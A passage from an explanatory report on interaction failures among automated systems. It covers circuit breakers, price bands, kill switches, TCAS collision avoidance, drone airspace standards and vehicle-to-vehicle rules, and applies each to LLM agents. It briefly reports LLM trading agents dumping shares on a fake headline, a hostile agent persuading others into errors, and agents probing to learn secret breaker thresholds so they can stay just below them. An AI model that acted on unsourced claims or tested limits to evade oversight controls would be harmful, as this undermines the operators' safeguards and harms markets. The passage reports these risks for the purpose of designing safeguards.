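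This case does not show whether the agents arrived at the same flawed check because of their shared model, their similar instructions or their conversation. Agents can also talk each other into mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which one persuasive, hostile agent reduced a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Using different models would therefore help only if the agents also reached their first answers separately.

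A company may not know it has this problem. It can choose its own model, but it usually can't find out which one a customer's or supplier's agent uses unless a contract requires disclosure. Two firms could each count the other's approval as an independent check even though both buy their models from the same provider.

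## Circuit breakers: halts, price bands and kill switches

A circuit breaker automatically pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, so nobody has to work out first which program is at fault. Two companies can accept a breaker that stops both of their agents even if they know nothing about each other's. The New York Stock Exchange has used circuit breakers since 1988, the year after a severe crash, according to Fortune (2020).

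Every breaker needs something to measure, a threshold, a list of what stops, a time limit and a way to restart. The main stock-market designs differ in all five:

| Breaker | Measures | Threshold | What stops | How long | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market, Levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 against the previous close | Down 7%, then 13% | All share trading | 15 minutes | Auctions |
| US market, Level 3 | The same | Down 20% | All share trading | Rest of the day | Next session |
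| US single share, daytime | Price against its recent average | 5% either way for most large shares | Trades outside the band, then all trading in that share | 5 minutes | Auction |
| US single share, overnight | Price against that evening's prices | 20% either way | Trades outside the band | No automatic pause | Not needed |
| China, January 2016 | Index of 300 large shares against the previous close | Down 5%, then 7% | All share trading | 15 minutes, then rest of the day | Auction, then next session |

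### Halts for the whole US market

The market-wide thresholds change daily with the S&P 500's previous close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Level 3 applies at any hour, but Levels 1 and 2 don't apply after 3:25 p.m., when a 15-minute halt would leave little time to reopen before the 4:00 close.

A Level 1 circuit breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide by the broker Moomoo. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days. Three of the four falls were more than the 7% threshold at the close, but the index never reached Level 2.

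A halt is meant to give people time to check prices, find cash and decide whether to buy. It can succeed without reversing a fall, and in March 2020 investors had good reasons to sell. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts that month had calmed trading without doing harm, and the SEC made the rules permanent in 2022. But the group's members help to run the system, and nobody can observe the same four days without halts to test their conclusion.

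### Price bands for single shares

In 2010 the lowest threshold for a market-wide halt was a 10% fall, which the Flash Crash didn't reach. Today's 7% threshold would have halted trading, because the S&P 500 fell more than 8% below its previous close. Individual shares can still fall much further than an index, and some fell to a cent that afternoon.

Price bands deal with those shares directly. The system is called limit up-limit down, and the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules. The reference price is normally the share's average over the past five minutes, and the band follows from it:

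band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The price band extends 5% either side of the reference price for shares above $3 in the main large-company indexes, and for many exchange-traded funds. If the reference price is $50, trades can take place only between $47.50 and $52.50. For most smaller companies' shares above $3, the band extends 10% either side, which at the same reference price is $45 to $55. The 5% bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

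If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading in the share pauses for five minutes unless someone accepts or cancels that offer in time. The same happens if the highest bid to buy rises to the top of the band. In 2025 there were 97,195 countdowns and 10,763 pauses, about 43 pauses per trading day. Shares in the thousand or so largest companies together had fewer than one pause a day.

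All US exchanges apply the same band, so a falling share can't trade at lower prices on another exchange, as Procter & Gamble's did in 2010.

Price bands limit how fast a share price can move, but not how far. The reference price falls along with the share price, so a share that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays about 3% below its reference and never touches a 5% band, even though it loses 26% in half an hour.

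The overnight version allows much more movement. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the bands run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and use two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade by 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $48 by 7:45 p.m., the lower limit is 20% below $48, or $38.40, and the upper limit is 20% above $50, or $60. If an exchange halts a share overnight, trading in it can't resume until the session ends, when more buyers are likely to be around. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that exchanges planned to start overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors.

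### When pauses hid the prices that others needed

On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower, and the price bands set off 1,278 trading pauses, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that 1,058 of the pauses involved 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of about three pauses per product.

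An exchange-traded fund is worth the total value of the shares it owns, and arbitrage normally keeps its price near that total. But in August 2015, nearly half of the shares that funds held didn't start trading on time at the New York Stock Exchange, because of safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly opening. Arbitrageurs could no longer tell what a fund was worth or easily sell its holdings. Some funds then traded far below the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015).

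Each safeguard probably worked as its designers intended, but together they removed prices that other firms' programs relied on. The missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq share opened on schedule. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause.

### China's four days with a breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The loss reached 7% within about seven minutes of reopening, which closed the market for the day. On Thursday the index was down 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and 7% within three minutes of the restart, so the market closed for the day again. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

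The first threshold was too low for the market. Chinese shares had often moved by 5% in a day during the previous year, so the breaker would stop trading on days that were bad but not extraordinary. The second threshold was only two percentage points below the first, compared with six in the US, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day.

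China kept its older daily limits on individual shares and has since loosened some of them. In July 2026 the exchanges raised the limit for shares that carry a risk warning from 5% to 10%, according to Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026).

### Whether traders race to sell before a halt

In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that if people fear a halt will stop them from selling, they sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

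The effect should be weak before a short halt and strong before one that closes the market for the day. Suppose an investor needs cash for a payment this evening, and the index is one point above the level that triggers a halt. A 15-minute halt would be a nuisance, but a halt until tomorrow would mean missing the payment, so the investor might accept a much lower price to sell now.

China's experience fits that prediction, since prices fell fastest when closure was near. But investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index fell another 5% on 11 January, when no breaker was in force. The breaker may have sped up the earlier selling, but it wasn't necessary for a large fall.

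The American halts of March 2020 offer little support for the magnet effect. Three of the four came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell during the session, although traders had watched futures fall overnight and could guess that a halt was coming. Research on Taiwan's daily price limits found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster as they neared the lower one. If fear of being trapped were the main cause, the effect should have been stronger near the lower limit.

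The magnet effect is probably real in some markets, but its size depends on how the circuit breaker is designed. Short first halts and widely spaced thresholds give people less reason to rush in orders before trading stops.

### Limits on a single firm

Circuit breakers that measure prices can miss a malfunction that is ruining a single firm. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders. The new software reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched on a function Knight had stopped using years before. The function kept sending orders without accounting for those already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

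Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The Knight case fails the first question of the test for an interaction failure because the fault lay inside one company. Other firms' programs traded with Knight, but its software would have sent the same flood of orders no matter who was trading with it.

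A US rule already covered this kind of accident. Since 2011 it has required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and reject any that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. The account that collected Knight's unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any system that could block orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013.

European rules that took effect in 2018 go further. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, size and number of its orders. It must also have a kill switch, a control that immediately cancels all its outstanding orders on every exchange. After a set number of repeated trades, the software must stop until a person turns it back on. US rules also require these order limits but give firms more freedom over how to shut down their systems.

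These limits also help against interaction failures, because a loop between two firms ends when either one stops. But each firm chooses its limits to protect itself, and many firms can sell at the same time while each stays within its own limits.

### Auctions instead of a race

Circuit breakers act after something has gone wrong. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a permanent change to how markets work. Exchanges normally process orders one by one, so traders gain by being faster than others. Under frequent batch auctions, an exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price.

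Suppose news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.10 while a market maker is still offering to sell at $10.00. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while ten rivals try to buy the share. If all eleven are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in eleven, so the market maker has to charge ordinary customers more to cover its losses. In a batch auction, the cancellation only has to arrive before the batch closes. Any rivals who still want the share must compete by offering more, and being a thousandth of a second faster gains them almost nothing.

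The economists studied price gaps between the E-mini and SPY, the two products at the centre of the Flash Crash. Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 as firms spent more and more on speed, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

Batch auctions would slow a selling spiral without necessarily stopping it. With one auction per second, twenty rounds of selling would take at least about twenty seconds, but if the feedback gain is above 1, each round would still trigger a larger one. Exchanges have also shown limited interest in batch auctions. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran them every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020.

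The idea may suit LLM agents better than share traders. In Microsoft's simulated market, buying agents tended to accept the first offer that arrived, which rewarded sellers for speed. A marketplace could hold all offers for ten seconds and deliver them together in random order, a delay that would hardly matter to someone choosing a restaurant.

### LLM traders under stock-market breakers

Some LLM agents already trade under these rules. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). Any of those agents that trades US shares is subject to the market-wide halts and price bands. This is the clearest current case of a circuit breaker that covers LLM agents from different owners.

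Wang and Saxena tested whether the bands would be enough. They first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in various situations. When they added an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation, two of the models always sold and the third sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

The researchers then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made the same choices with the same probabilities. Each agent decided once every four minutes, at staggered times. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run. The daytime price band never led to a pause in 300 runs with the headline.

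The slow fall described earlier probably explains much of this. The agents' sales took four minutes, and the reference price fell as they sold. A steady fall over four minutes would have to reach about 8% to touch a 5% band. Regulators designed the bands after a crash in which prices collapsed within seconds, and LLM agents are too slow to trigger them in the same way.

Two other controls did prevent the crash:

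- **A fast freeze.** When the price fell unusually far within a minute, software stopped the agents from placing orders for ten minutes, without waiting for a language model to respond.
- **A hard loss limit.** An agent whose loss exceeded 3% could no longer trade. An ordinary stop order would have sold the shares at that point and pushed the price down further.

The freeze was far more sensitive than the band. In the simulation's quiet market, a fall of about 0.2% within a minute would trigger the freeze. On a real exchange, ordinary news would often cause a fall that large, so users would face many false alarms. The loss limit has a drawback too, because it leaves the customer holding a share that may keep falling.

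The same controls helped when there was no false headline. A large sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, and by 17.3% when the market included 400 agents that tended to sell as the price fell. This case is closer to an interaction failure, although all 400 agents copied one model's behaviour. The simulated share was also thinly traded, so 400 agents would have much less effect on the price of a share like Apple's.

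Knight's mistake of leaving a limit unconnected is common in published agent designs. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven trading systems and found none that enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. In one, the only stop-loss was a field the model filled in when writing its report. These were research prototypes that couldn't place real orders, but builders copy them.

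### Where to put a breaker for other agents

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but an AI agent that books deliveries or settles insurance claims may deal with a marketplace, a payment network, several online tools and a model provider. Each of the companies involved sees only part of what happens.

| Who runs the breaker | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
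| Marketplace | Offers, prices and orders on its own site | Trades there, or one company's agent | Activity on other sites |
| Payment network | Amounts, payers and payees across many sites | Payments that haven't settled | Messages, price changes and unpaid bookings |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own service | Those requests | What agents do with the answers |
| Model provider | Text that its own models read and write | Any agent that uses its models | Agents on other models |

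A marketplace is the best place to catch the insurance cycle from the previous section, in which 9,000 customers' agents all moved to the cheapest company every month. The marketplace would see the switching and could limit it. A model provider that served 40% of those customers could freeze only its own 3,600 agents. If the frozen agents were evenly divided among the three companies, the other 5,400 would still move together, and the cheapest company would raise its price by $3.60 instead of $6.

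The model provider is better placed to stop the loop in which two companies' agents passed a damaged-parcel claim back and forth. No money moves and no marketplace is involved, but either agent's model provider could notice the repetition and stop that agent. It would have to monitor its customers' business messages, which many customers would dislike.

A model provider's breaker is also the most dangerous to get wrong. If it stopped every agent on a popular model, thousands of unrelated businesses would lose a service at once, which is a common-mode failure. Limits on one customer's account are much safer, but they don't detect feedback loops between different customers' agents.

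As of early December 2026, no company seems to have documented a working circuit breaker outside financial markets that measures the combined behaviour of different companies' agents and stops them together.

### Delays, tiers and hidden triggers

Most designs for such a breaker are still proposals. Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, to give companies and regulators time to respond. They also suggest cooling-off periods before a deal becomes final. Either would have helped the buyer whose agent agreed to a price above its new limit.

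Delays can backfire if agents can't see pending orders. Suppose 9,000 agents choose the cheapest insurer on Monday and their orders take effect on Friday. The insurer's price doesn't change in between, so agents that check on Tuesday and Wednesday choose it too. The marketplace would need to show the pending orders, or ask each agent to confirm at the new price.

Reid and colleagues also propose breakers with several levels, which would slow requests first and pause the whole system only if that failed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence for markets of AI agents and adds conditions for restarting. Restarting deserves as much attention as halting. After the Amazon outage, servers all tried to renew their leases at once and overwhelmed the system that handled the renewals. A thousand paused agents could overwhelm a system in the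 same way unless the operator let them back in gradually.

For shared resources, Reid and colleagues want the triggers kept secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. This should also weaken the magnet effect, since nobody can race towards an unknown threshold. But agents can discover a threshold by repeatedly testing it, and a company whose agent stops may not know whether a breaker or a fault stopped it.

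Fishing suggests a better answer, which is to give each agent its own limit. Suppose the five agents that share a lake may take a total of 50 tonnes a month, after which the lake closes. Each agent then has good reason to fish as fast as possible on the first day. Alaska's halibut fishery had this problem, and by the early 1990s its season had shrunk to a day or two. Individual quotas introduced in 1995 let boats spread their fishing over months. Giving each agent its own 10 tonnes would likewise remove the reason to rush, provided that an owner couldn't get a larger share by registering more agents.

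A price floor can work in a similar way. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulation of online markets, LLM sellers undercut each other in a destructive spiral, and firms that kept their prices above cost steadied the market. But a marketplace that imposed one floor on all its sellers might look like it was fixing prices, so a limit each seller sets for itself is legally safer.

The hardest problem is a failure that spreads across several marketplaces or services. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a related proposal, calls for oversight that works at machine speed, but someone needs the authority to use it. US exchanges can halt together because they share an SEC-approved plan. Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has brought together the operators of agent services to write a similar plan, and that an operator who stopped everyone might not be legally protected against claims from companies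 that lost business.

### When stopping is not safe

Halting trading works well for shares because an unfilled order can usually be cancelled with little harm. But a halt can still cause harm. A fund that has bought one half of a hedge and can't buy the other is exposed until trading resumes, and the pause in sterling futures in 2016 may have deepened a crash in another market.

A moving car can't always stop safely where it is. It may need to cross a junction or clear a traffic lane first, and stalled robotaxis have blocked streets and emergency crews. A kill switch for a fleet should therefore send cars to a safe place instead of cutting their power, which means each car needs enough working software to get there.

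LLM agents fall in between, depending on the task. An agent that is comparing hotels can safely stop at any moment. One that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system and deleted the originals could leave both systems unusable if it stops. If an agent stops after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel, its owner has only part of the trip booked.

Banks treat a transfer as a single unit. If software takes $500 from one account and fails before adding it to the other, the system restores the $500. Agents that work across several companies can rarely undo a half-finished task this way, because no shared system can reverse an airline's charge, a hotel's booking and an email that someone has already read.

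A more practical breaker would immediately refuse new tasks and let existing ones continue to the next safe stopping point, with a time limit in case an agent never reaches it. The agent's owner would have to mark those points in advance. The breaker would also have to notify the other companies' agents of the stop, because an agent that receives no answer may send its request again.

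## Agreed rules for giving way among aircraft, drones and cars

A circuit breaker can stop two machines that are in each other's way, but it doesn't settle which should move first. Both need to follow the same rule to decide that. In the earlier example, the two robotaxi companies each had their own rule about which car should reverse.

Two machines can follow the same rule and still clash if they disagree about the facts. Suppose the car nearer to an opening has to reverse. If each car measures 20 metres to its own opening and 19 to the other car's, both will wait. A complete rule has to cover such near-ties, and airliners have had one that does since the 1990s.

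### How two airliners choose opposite directions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, is a last resort for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of the controllers and tells pilots to climb or descend. A guide by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how:

1. The unit sends out radio signals, and nearby aircraft reply through their transponders, the same radios that answer air traffic control's radar. The replies give the other aircraft's distance and direction, and usually its altitude.
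2. The unit divides the distance by the speed at which the aircraft are closing, which gives the time left. It first warns the pilots to look for traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to manoeuvre.
3. To choose the instruction, it models both a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot starts within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough distance without doing so.
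4. It sends its choice to the other aircraft once a second. If it has chosen to climb, the message restricts the other unit to descending. A unit that receives such a message before it has chosen normally takes the opposite direction.
5. Occasionally both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction. Every transponder has its own numerical address, and the unit with the higher address reverses its choice.

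If 35 seconds remain and the pilots take five seconds to react, each aircraft can move about 750 feet up or down. Two aircraft that start at the same altitude end up 1,500 feet apart if they go in opposite directions, but remain at the same altitude as each other if they go the same way. It hardly matters which one climbs, so an arbitrary tie-break works. Their addresses can provide it because they are never equal and each unit has both. The address rule takes one round, whereas two very cautious robotaxis in the earlier model needed ten and a half on average to resolve their standoff.

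The rule works only if every manufacturer uses the same one. Suppose one maker's units reversed when they had the higher address and another's when they had the lower. In any tie between the two makers, either both units would reverse or neither would, so the aircraft would always go the same way. Two units from the same maker would still work correctly together. To prevent this mismatch, a shared specification sets out the logic in detail. Bendix-King and Honeywell both built early units to that specification, and United and Northwest flew them in trials.

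The specification also has to work with older equipment. Later versions can reverse an instruction during an encounter if the situation changes. The aircraft with the lower address starts the reversal and the other follows, even if it has an older version.

TCAS also helps prevent collisions with aircraft that don't carry it, as long as they have a transponder that reports altitude. It was designed this way to improve on systems from the 1960s and 1970s, which protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. Safety studies cited in the FAA guide estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, but would also cause a few that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

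### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Everyone on both aircraft died. Both had working TCAS units, which had given compatible instructions.

The timings come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry. The aircraft were crossing almost at right angles, both at about 36,000 feet. At 21:34:42 (UTC) both units warned of traffic. The aircraft were 9.9 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 nautical miles per second, which left 49 seconds.

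Seven seconds later a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet. As its crew began descending, at 21:34:56, the two TCAS units instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed at once. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order to descend.

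The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent at 21:35:19, but the controller missed the message. Part of it was garbled because both pilots transmitted at once, and the rest came while another aircraft was calling on the controller's second frequency. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions.

The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by then. If the Boeing had stayed level, as it would have without TCAS, the Tupolev would have passed well below it. The possible combinations look like this:

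| Tupolev's crew follows | Boeing's crew follows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS (climb) | TCAS (descend) | Miss |
| TCAS (climb) | Controller (stay level) | Miss |
| Controller (descend) | Controller (stay level) | Miss |
| Controller (descend) | TCAS (descend) | Collision |

Überlingen strictly fails the first question of the test for an interaction failure, because one company made both TCAS units and the conflicting order came from a person. But it resembles an interaction failure, because either the controller's late instruction or the TCAS instructions would probably have prevented the crash alone, but together they caused it.

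The crews had been trained on TCAS, and the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres that went against TCAS instructions. But the BFU found that the wider rules were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the danger and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

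### What changed after the crash

Three months after the crash, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless following it would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets international aviation rules, later adopted that principle. A controller who knows that a crew is following TCAS must not issue orders against it. The change gave TCAS priority over controllers, but didn't make either better at spotting danger.

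The software changed too, because pilots might still disobey. Version 7.1 can recognise when two aircraft at nearly the same height are both climbing or both descending, and reverse the instructions. In a case like Überlingen, that could mean telling the Boeing to climb, because the Tupolev was already descending. The designers also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old instruction by climbing or descending faster.

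These fixes took years. Two aircraft narrowly missed each other over Japan in 2001 after pilots manoeuvred against TCAS instructions, but the specification for version 7.1 wasn't ready until June 2008. Adopting the original system took even longer. The first serious work on such systems followed a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress ordered the US requirement for airliners with more than 30 passenger seats after another collision, over California in 1986, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) dates that requirement to the end of 1993.

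### How rival delivery drones share the sky

Delivery drones can avoid many conflicts before take-off because their routes are planned in advance by software. ASTM, an organisation that publishes technical standards, has one for this called F3548. It lets a company's planning software coordinate with its rivals' software, without anyone at the two companies having to talk. In outline:

1. The software describes a planned flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time.
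2. It asks a common discovery service which other companies have flights nearby. The service doesn't hold all the details of those flights, but it knows whom to ask.
3. The software gets the details directly from the other companies' systems and checks whether any blocks overlap in both space and time.
4. If there's a conflict, it changes the route or the time. A flight with higher priority, such as an emergency, can take airspace that an ordinary flight has already reserved, and the ordinary flight must then replan. Between equals, whoever reserved the airspace first keeps it.
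5. It submits the plan together with the current version number of every relevant flight it has checked. If any number is missing or out of date, the service refuses the plan.

The last step guards against the mistake behind the Amazon outage, because a company's software can't reserve airspace based on an old check. In a test report from InterUSS, the open-source project that maintains a version of the discovery service, the service rejects an overlapping flight filed without the existing flight's version number and returns the conflicting plan.

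Several organisations can host synchronised copies of the discovery service, so no single company has to run it. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) says this was partly for reliability and partly so that nobody had to "pick a winner". This reduces the risk that one host's failure grounds everyone, although a bug in software shared by all the hosts could still do so.

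### Dallas and the limits of first come, first served

The main American test of the standard is in the suburbs of Dallas, where the FAA first authorised the delivery companies Zipline and Wing to share airspace by exchanging planned routes. Alphabet's Wing began coordinating daily deliveries with a competitor, Flytrex, in May 2025, according to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026).

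According to a Flytrex press release published by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace over two suburbs in January and February 2026, with no conflicts. In one suburb, Wing's base was 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Seventeen companies were taking part in the wider US programme by January.

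The headline gives a larger figure of nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, which the text doesn't explain. Daily flights grew by 215% from January to February, so February probably accounted for about 6,000 of the 8,000. The larger figure may reflect later growth.

These are a participant's own figures, and they don't include how many plans would have clashed without the system. If very few would have, a record of no conflicts is weak evidence that the standard works. But the figures are still good evidence that two competitors can run such a system every day, which nobody has shown for robotaxis.

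Heavy demand could keep some flights from being accepted. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulates a sudden airspace restriction that forces 40 planned flights to replan at once. Each time the service accepts one flight, it can make other companies' checks out of date, so they have to start again. If ten nearby flights all checked at the same moment and only one got through per round, five would still not be accepted after Jessen's limit of five attempts, even if none of their routes overlapped.

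When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds each. That delay would be a nuisance for a drone on the ground, but one already in the air in the simulation had only 60 seconds to get a new plan approved before it had to declare a problem and perhaps end its flight early. Jessen concludes that urgent requests need some form of priority or better synchronisation. The simulation covered only one scenario, and its companies didn't try to reroute or negotiate, so the exact times matter less than the way retries pile up.

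Jessen also found that a company with a faster connection to the discovery service was more likely to get its flights accepted. First come, first served could therefore start a smaller version of the race for speed among share traders. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) points out that the rule also favours companies that can plan early. A firm that inspects roofs can book airspace days ahead, but a restaurant doesn't know its delivery orders in advance. Auctions would avoid this but favour richer companies.

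Planned routes also can't cover everything in the sky. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, a 2026 paper on messages between drones, describes these messages as adding to a layered system of shared plans before take-off, adjustments in flight, and onboard collision avoidance as a last resort. Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about how much to rely on planning ahead versus avoiding conflicts in flight, according to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*. The final US rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

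### What cars could tell each other

Cars can send each other messages by short-range radio, called vehicle-to-vehicle communication. The basic message, sent about ten times a second, gives the car's position, speed, direction and braking. These messages would help a driver who can't see round a corner, but they wouldn't settle which car should reverse on a narrow street.

SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes in a standard called J3216. On a blocked street they might work like this:

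| Class | What one car sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | Where it is and what it detects | "There is an opening 15 metres behind me" |
| B: intent-sharing | What it plans to do | "I am going to reverse" |
| C: agreement-seeking | A proposal that others can accept or reject | "I'll reverse if you wait" |
| D: prescriptive | An order that the receiver must follow | A road authority's computer orders one car to reverse |

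Cars that share their intentions still need a tie-break, because both might announce at the same moment that they are going to reverse. J3216 defines terms for describing cooperation but doesn't include a rule about who goes first.

Cars from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox don't appear to tell each other their intentions by radio today. None of the companies is known to have announced such a link, and the Chinese report blamed the October standoff in Austin on the cars' inability to negotiate. The cars can signal with indicators and brake lights, which every road user already understands.

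Governments haven't required them to go further. In 2016 NHTSA proposed requiring new American cars to carry radios for status messages. Carmakers disagreed about which type to use, the communications regulator gave more than half of the reserved frequencies to Wi-Fi in 2020, and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023. Rules from 2024 allow a newer, cellular type of radio on the remaining frequencies but don't require anyone to install it. The federal framework for automated vehicles announced in 2025 dealt with crash reports and exemptions from equipment rules instead.

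European Union governments blocked a proposal in 2019 that favoured one type of radio, though some carmakers, including Volkswagen, have fitted radios voluntarily. EU and United Nations approval rules for automated driving have focused on whether each vehicle is safe by itself. China has done more to promote connected cars, with pilot projects in 20 cities that link them to roadside equipment, but these projects do not amount to a national requirement that rival companies' cars negotiate with each other. The UN and China were still developing their rules for automated driving in 2026, so this may change.

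### Why not to depend on messages

The most obvious objection is that many road users will never send these messages. Pedestrians and cyclists don't carry the radios, and cars without them will stay on the road for many years. If a fraction *f* of cars have radios, the chance that both cars in a random meeting have them is *f*². Messages could therefore help in only 1% of meetings if 10% of cars had radios, and in only 25% if half did.

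This argument is much weaker for robotaxis. Three companies own nearly all the robotaxis in Austin and could in principle put a radio in every one. Whenever cars from those fleets met, both would then have radios, even if no other car in the city did.

Messages can also be false. A digital signature can show that a message came from an approved car, but not that it is true. A car with a faulty sensor could send a validly signed message that gives the wrong position. TCAS has a similar weakness, because it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. Messages can fail to arrive as well, as the Boeing crew's did at Überlingen.

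The radios would also add roughly $135 to $300 to the cost of each new car, according to NHTSA's 2016 proposal. The first buyers would pay this for little benefit at first, because almost no other cars would have radios to exchange messages with theirs.

### Rules that work in silence

A car can also stay safe by making cautious assumptions about what others might do. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an engineers' organisation, lists the kinds of assumptions that an automated car's safety model should include, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, had published a formula in 2017 that shows how such assumptions work. In a simplified form, for two cars at the same speed *v*, the safe following distance is:

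distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *b*₁) − *v*² / (2 × *b*₂)

Here *t* is the following car's response time, *b*₁ is the braking it can count on, and *b*₂ is the hardest the car ahead might brake. At 54 km/h (15 metres per second), with a response time of half a second and *b*₁ at 4 metres per second squared, the distance is about 22 metres if *b*₂ is 8 metres per second squared and about 17 metres if it is 6. The cars exchange no data, and each company can choose its own values because IEEE 2846 doesn't fix them.

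Assumptions like these prevent collisions but not standoffs. If each car on a narrow street assumes that the other might advance, both will wait indefinitely, so they also need a default rule for which one goes first.

Some default rules already exist. When two vehicles meet on a sloping road too narrow for both, California law requires the driver going downhill to back up if necessary. Two automated cars could follow this rule without communicating by radio, and a human driver could follow it too. But it doesn't help on a flat street, and other traffic rules also have gaps. For example, if four cars reach a crossroads together and each gives way to the car on its right, none of them can go.

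A random delay could fill those gaps. Suppose two cars meet on a flat street and each picks a whole number of seconds from 1 to 10. The car with the shorter wait reverses, and the other sees it move and stays put. They tie 10% of the time and pick again, so they need about 1.1 tries on average. Rival companies could also copy the TCAS tie-break by having the car with the lower number plate reverse, where cars must carry a front plate and a camera can read it.

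Aviation uses both messages and defaults. If a TCAS unit hasn't received the other aircraft's choice, it chooses based on the two aircraft's positions and movements, just as it would if the other aircraft had no TCAS. Robotaxi companies could likewise agree on a default first and add messages later. They would have to publish the rule and follow it, but they wouldn't have to wait for radios to be fitted.

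## What protocols for software agents settle and leave open

Software agents already exchange messages, whereas robotaxi companies would need to add radios before their cars could negotiate. A protocol sets an agreed format for those messages and rules for responding to them. It can prevent some interaction failures, but messages can also cause new ones, as happened with email long before LLM agents existed.

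### How email stopped answering itself

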